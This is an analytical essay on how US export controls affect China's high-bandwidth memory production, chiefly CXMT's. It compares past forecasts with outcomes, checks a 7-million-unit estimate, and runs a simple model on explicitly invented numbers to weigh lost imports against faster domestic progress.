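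Huawei bonds whole wafers together, as YMTC does, so bad dies end up in the stacks. If 85% of the dies work, only 44% of five-layer stacks contain five good ones. A conference paper also doesn't show that Huawei can mass-produce the design. It isn't known whether Huawei's Ascend 950 chips use this memory. Huawei hasn't named the manufacturer of the memory in those chips, so reports about CXMT may miss some Chinese output.

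### Early or late?

| Date of forecast | Forecast or estimate | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | SemiAnalysis: HBM3E could ship by mid-2025 | Small batches about 14 months late, mass production about 17 months late |
| December 2024 | Wang: CXMT six to eight years behind | About two and a half or four and a half years behind, depending on the measure |
| Spring 2025 | Wang: HBM3 in the first half of 2026 | Missed |
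| Spring 2025 | Hyundai Motor Securities: HBM3E in 2027 | Slightly early |
| February 2026 | AI Frontiers: about 7 million units of Chinese HBM in 2026 | Almost certainly missed |

The size of the gap depends on whether we judge CXMT's product by its name or its performance. The leaders have supplied HBM3E since 2024, which puts CXMT about two and a half years behind by name. But SK Hynix has made HBM3 since 2022, so if CXMT's product performs like HBM3, the gap is closer to four and a half years. The leaders are now mass-producing HBM4.

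The same ambiguity affects Wang's forecasts. Judged by product name, CXMT missed his date for HBM3 and then reached HBM3E in a year when he thought that unlikely. But it delivered memory with roughly the performance he had predicted, about five months late.

CXMT has closed much of the gap with the Korean companies since it made its first HBM, partly by skipping HBM2E. It began making HBM2 in 2024, eight years after they did, but it had to learn to make ordinary DRAM first. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how fast it could move once it made HBM a priority.

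SemiAnalysis's forecast is the closest available guide to what would have happened without the December 2024 rule. It appeared about two months before Washington began to signal HBM controls, by the dates in AI Frontiers. The earlier limits on tools and the block on EUV machines already applied. Taken literally, the forecast implies that the rule delayed HBM3E by about 17 months.

That relies too heavily on one forecast. SemiAnalysis wrote only that CXMT "could" begin shipping by then, and new memory is often late for reasons unrelated to export controls. Samsung could buy all the tools that CXMT couldn't, yet it struggled for much of two years to get its HBM3E through Nvidia's tests.

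Beating a forecast is equally weak evidence that the controls sped CXMT up. Wang made his December 2024 estimate with less information than he had a few months later, so CXMT would probably have beaten it under any US policy. We could attribute the difference to the controls only if we knew that Wang had judged everything else correctly, including CXMT's skill, the AI boom and the tools CXMT had already bought.

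### The estimate of 7 million units

AI Frontiers estimated in February 2026 that Chinese companies could make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, mostly HBM3. It said this was enough for about 600,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, its main data-centre processor from 2022. The estimate assumes eight stacks per chip, and that 70% of the finished chips work:

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 = 612,500 chips

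The calculation works only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million individual dies would make 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for only about 77,000 working chips. The 70% yield applies to finished AI chips, not to CXMT's memory, so the calculation also requires all 7 million stacks to work.

CXMT almost certainly fell far short of this. Suppose it had devoted 30,000 wafers a month to HBM3E in both November and December, a level Wang and colleagues expected it to reach only by the end of the year. Assume also that 500 dies fit on a wafer, a round figure for dies of about 120 square millimetres. That would give 30 million dies, enough for 3.75 million stacks. At a 40% yield, 1.5 million stacks would work, and at 25%, fewer than a million would. Even this estimate is generous, because wafers take months to become finished memory.

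Earlier batches and other Chinese makers would add to the total, but nothing in the reports suggests they added millions of stacks. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei would build 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 also looks high, unless Huawei has a large undisclosed source.

Morgan Stanley expects Chinese firms to supply enough HBM3E for about 800,000 AI chips in 2027, according to 林 (2026) in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*. Under AI Frontiers' assumptions, that would take about 9 million stacks, although chips with larger stacks would need fewer. If Morgan Stanley is right, Chinese output will pass AI Frontiers' predicted level about a year late, but with a newer generation of memory.

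Under the same forecast, more than 80% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2027 would not use Chinese HBM. That implies total shipments of more than 4 million chips, some of which will use foreign HBM or none. Domestic HBM output could therefore grow very quickly in 2027 and still meet only a small part of the country's needs.

### A simple model

The two effects of the controls can be written as one equation:

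arrival with controls = arrival without controls − years saved by extra effort + years lost to missing tools

"Extra effort" includes everything that captive customers, public money and political pressure add because of the controls. "Controls" here means only the December 2024 rule, so the earlier restrictions apply both with and without that rule.

For HBM3E, the date on the left is roughly November 2026. If CXMT would otherwise have started in mid-2025, as SemiAnalysis thought possible, the years lost exceed the years saved by about 1.4. If it would otherwise have started in November 2028, the years saved exceed the years lost by two. Only the date on the left is on record, so we can't tell which is right.

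The equation also leaves out imports, which matter as much as domestic output to a company that needs memory now. The table below includes them, in millions of working stacks a year. The numbers are invented, but those for domestic output with controls are meant to roughly match the record for 2025 and 2026 and Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027.

The table assumes that extra effort saves two years and missing tools add a one-year delay, so Chinese HBM arrives a year sooner with controls. It also assumes that China would import 10 million stacks a year without controls and smuggles in 1 million with them. Some smuggling clearly continues. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some clients to find their own memory.

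| Year | Domestic HBM, with controls | Domestic HBM, without controls | Total HBM, with controls | Total HBM, without controls | Change in total due to controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| 2026 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| 2027 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 11 | −2 |
| 2028 | 16 | 8 | 17 | 18 | −1 |
| 2029 | 26 | 16 | 27 | 26 | +1 |
| 2030 | 38 | 26 | 39 | 36 | +3 |

In this example, the controls speed up China's HBM production, as critics argue, and domestic output is higher with controls than without them in every year from 2026. But China has less HBM in total under the controls until 2029, when its total supply overtakes what it would have had without them.

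The controls start to raise China's annual supply of stacks when they add more domestic output than they remove in imports. Being a year ahead adds one year's growth to domestic output. That gain is 8 million stacks in 2028, still fewer than the 9 million lost imports, but it reaches 10 million in 2029 and exceeds them.

Even after the crossing, China has to make up for the earlier shortage. Over the six years, it gets 95 million stacks with controls and 111 million without them, a loss of 16 million. The AI chips that Chinese companies could not build in 2026 would also have been worth more to them than the same number built in 2030, because chips improve and the companies need computing power now.

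Stockpiling reduces the six-year loss to 9 million stacks if the 7 million Samsung stacks that Chinese buyers rushed to get in December 2024 replaced purchases they would have made in 2025 and 2026. The crossing still happens in 2029, because the stockpile is used up by then.

### Changing the years saved and lost

The next table keeps the same domestic output with controls, since the controls are in place, and changes the assumptions about what would have happened without them. Imports stay the same. The last row also assumes domestic output with controls of 52 million in 2031.

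| Years saved by effort | Years lost to missing tools | Chinese HBM arrives | Total in 2030, with controls | Total in 2030, without controls | Year in which controls first raise the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Two years sooner | 39 | 26 | 2028 |
| 2 | 1 | One year sooner | 39 | 36 | 2029 |
| 1 | 1 | At the same time | 39 | 48 | Never |
| 1 | 2 | One year later | 39 | 62 | Never |

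If the speed-up and the delay cancel out, the controls leave China 9 million stacks short every year for as long as the ban lasts. China's total supply can end up higher only if the controls, on balance, make Chinese HBM arrive sooner, and even then it may take years. If they speed it up by three years and delay it by one, annual supply is higher from 2028, but China doesn't make up for its earlier losses until 2030.

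The results also depend heavily on how much Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would have sold to China without the ban, so disagreements about how much the ban hurts China are partly about those sales. The world shortage might have left foreign makers with only 5 million stacks a year to sell there, in which case, with two years saved and one lost, the lines would cross in 2027 instead of 2029. If imports had instead started at 10 million stacks and grown by 2 million a year, the lines wouldn't cross by 2030.

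Allowing for the lower quality of Chinese stacks delays the point at which controls increase China's total supply. If a Chinese stack performs like HBM3 and a foreign one like HBM3E, the Chinese stack provides about two-thirds of the bandwidth, so the 10 million extra Chinese stacks in 2029 make up for fewer than 7 million foreign ones. With two years saved and one lost, total bandwidth would not be higher with controls until 2031, or later if the foreign stacks were HBM4.

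### If the tools run short later

So far, the model has used the same delay from missing tools for every generation of CXMT's HBM. That is probably too simple, because the company stockpiled tools and the hardest steps come with later generations. The delay could be small for HBM3E and much larger for the generations after it.

Suppose domestic output with controls rises to 8 million stacks in 2027 as before, but then grows more slowly, to 12 million in 2028, 14 million in 2029 and 15 million in 2030. Without controls, it follows the path in the first table. With controls, China is ahead of that path until 2028, then 2 million stacks behind in 2029 and 11 million behind in 2030, and its total supply never catches up with the no-controls case. Effort still saves two years, but missing tools now cause a delay of about three years instead of one.

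On this path, the controls would seem to have backfired if judged in 2027 but to have worked if judged in 2030. CXMT's start on HBM3E in November 2026 fits this path and one of continued rapid output growth equally well.

The next few years should help show which of these paths China is on. 林 reports that CXMT aims to raise its HBM3E yield to 50–70% by the second quarter of 2027. Nomura says the company plans to expand its total capacity from about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to about 600,000 in 2030. If CXMT completes that expansion, a shortage of tools will not have stopped it from building plants, though the shortage could still hold back its HBM.
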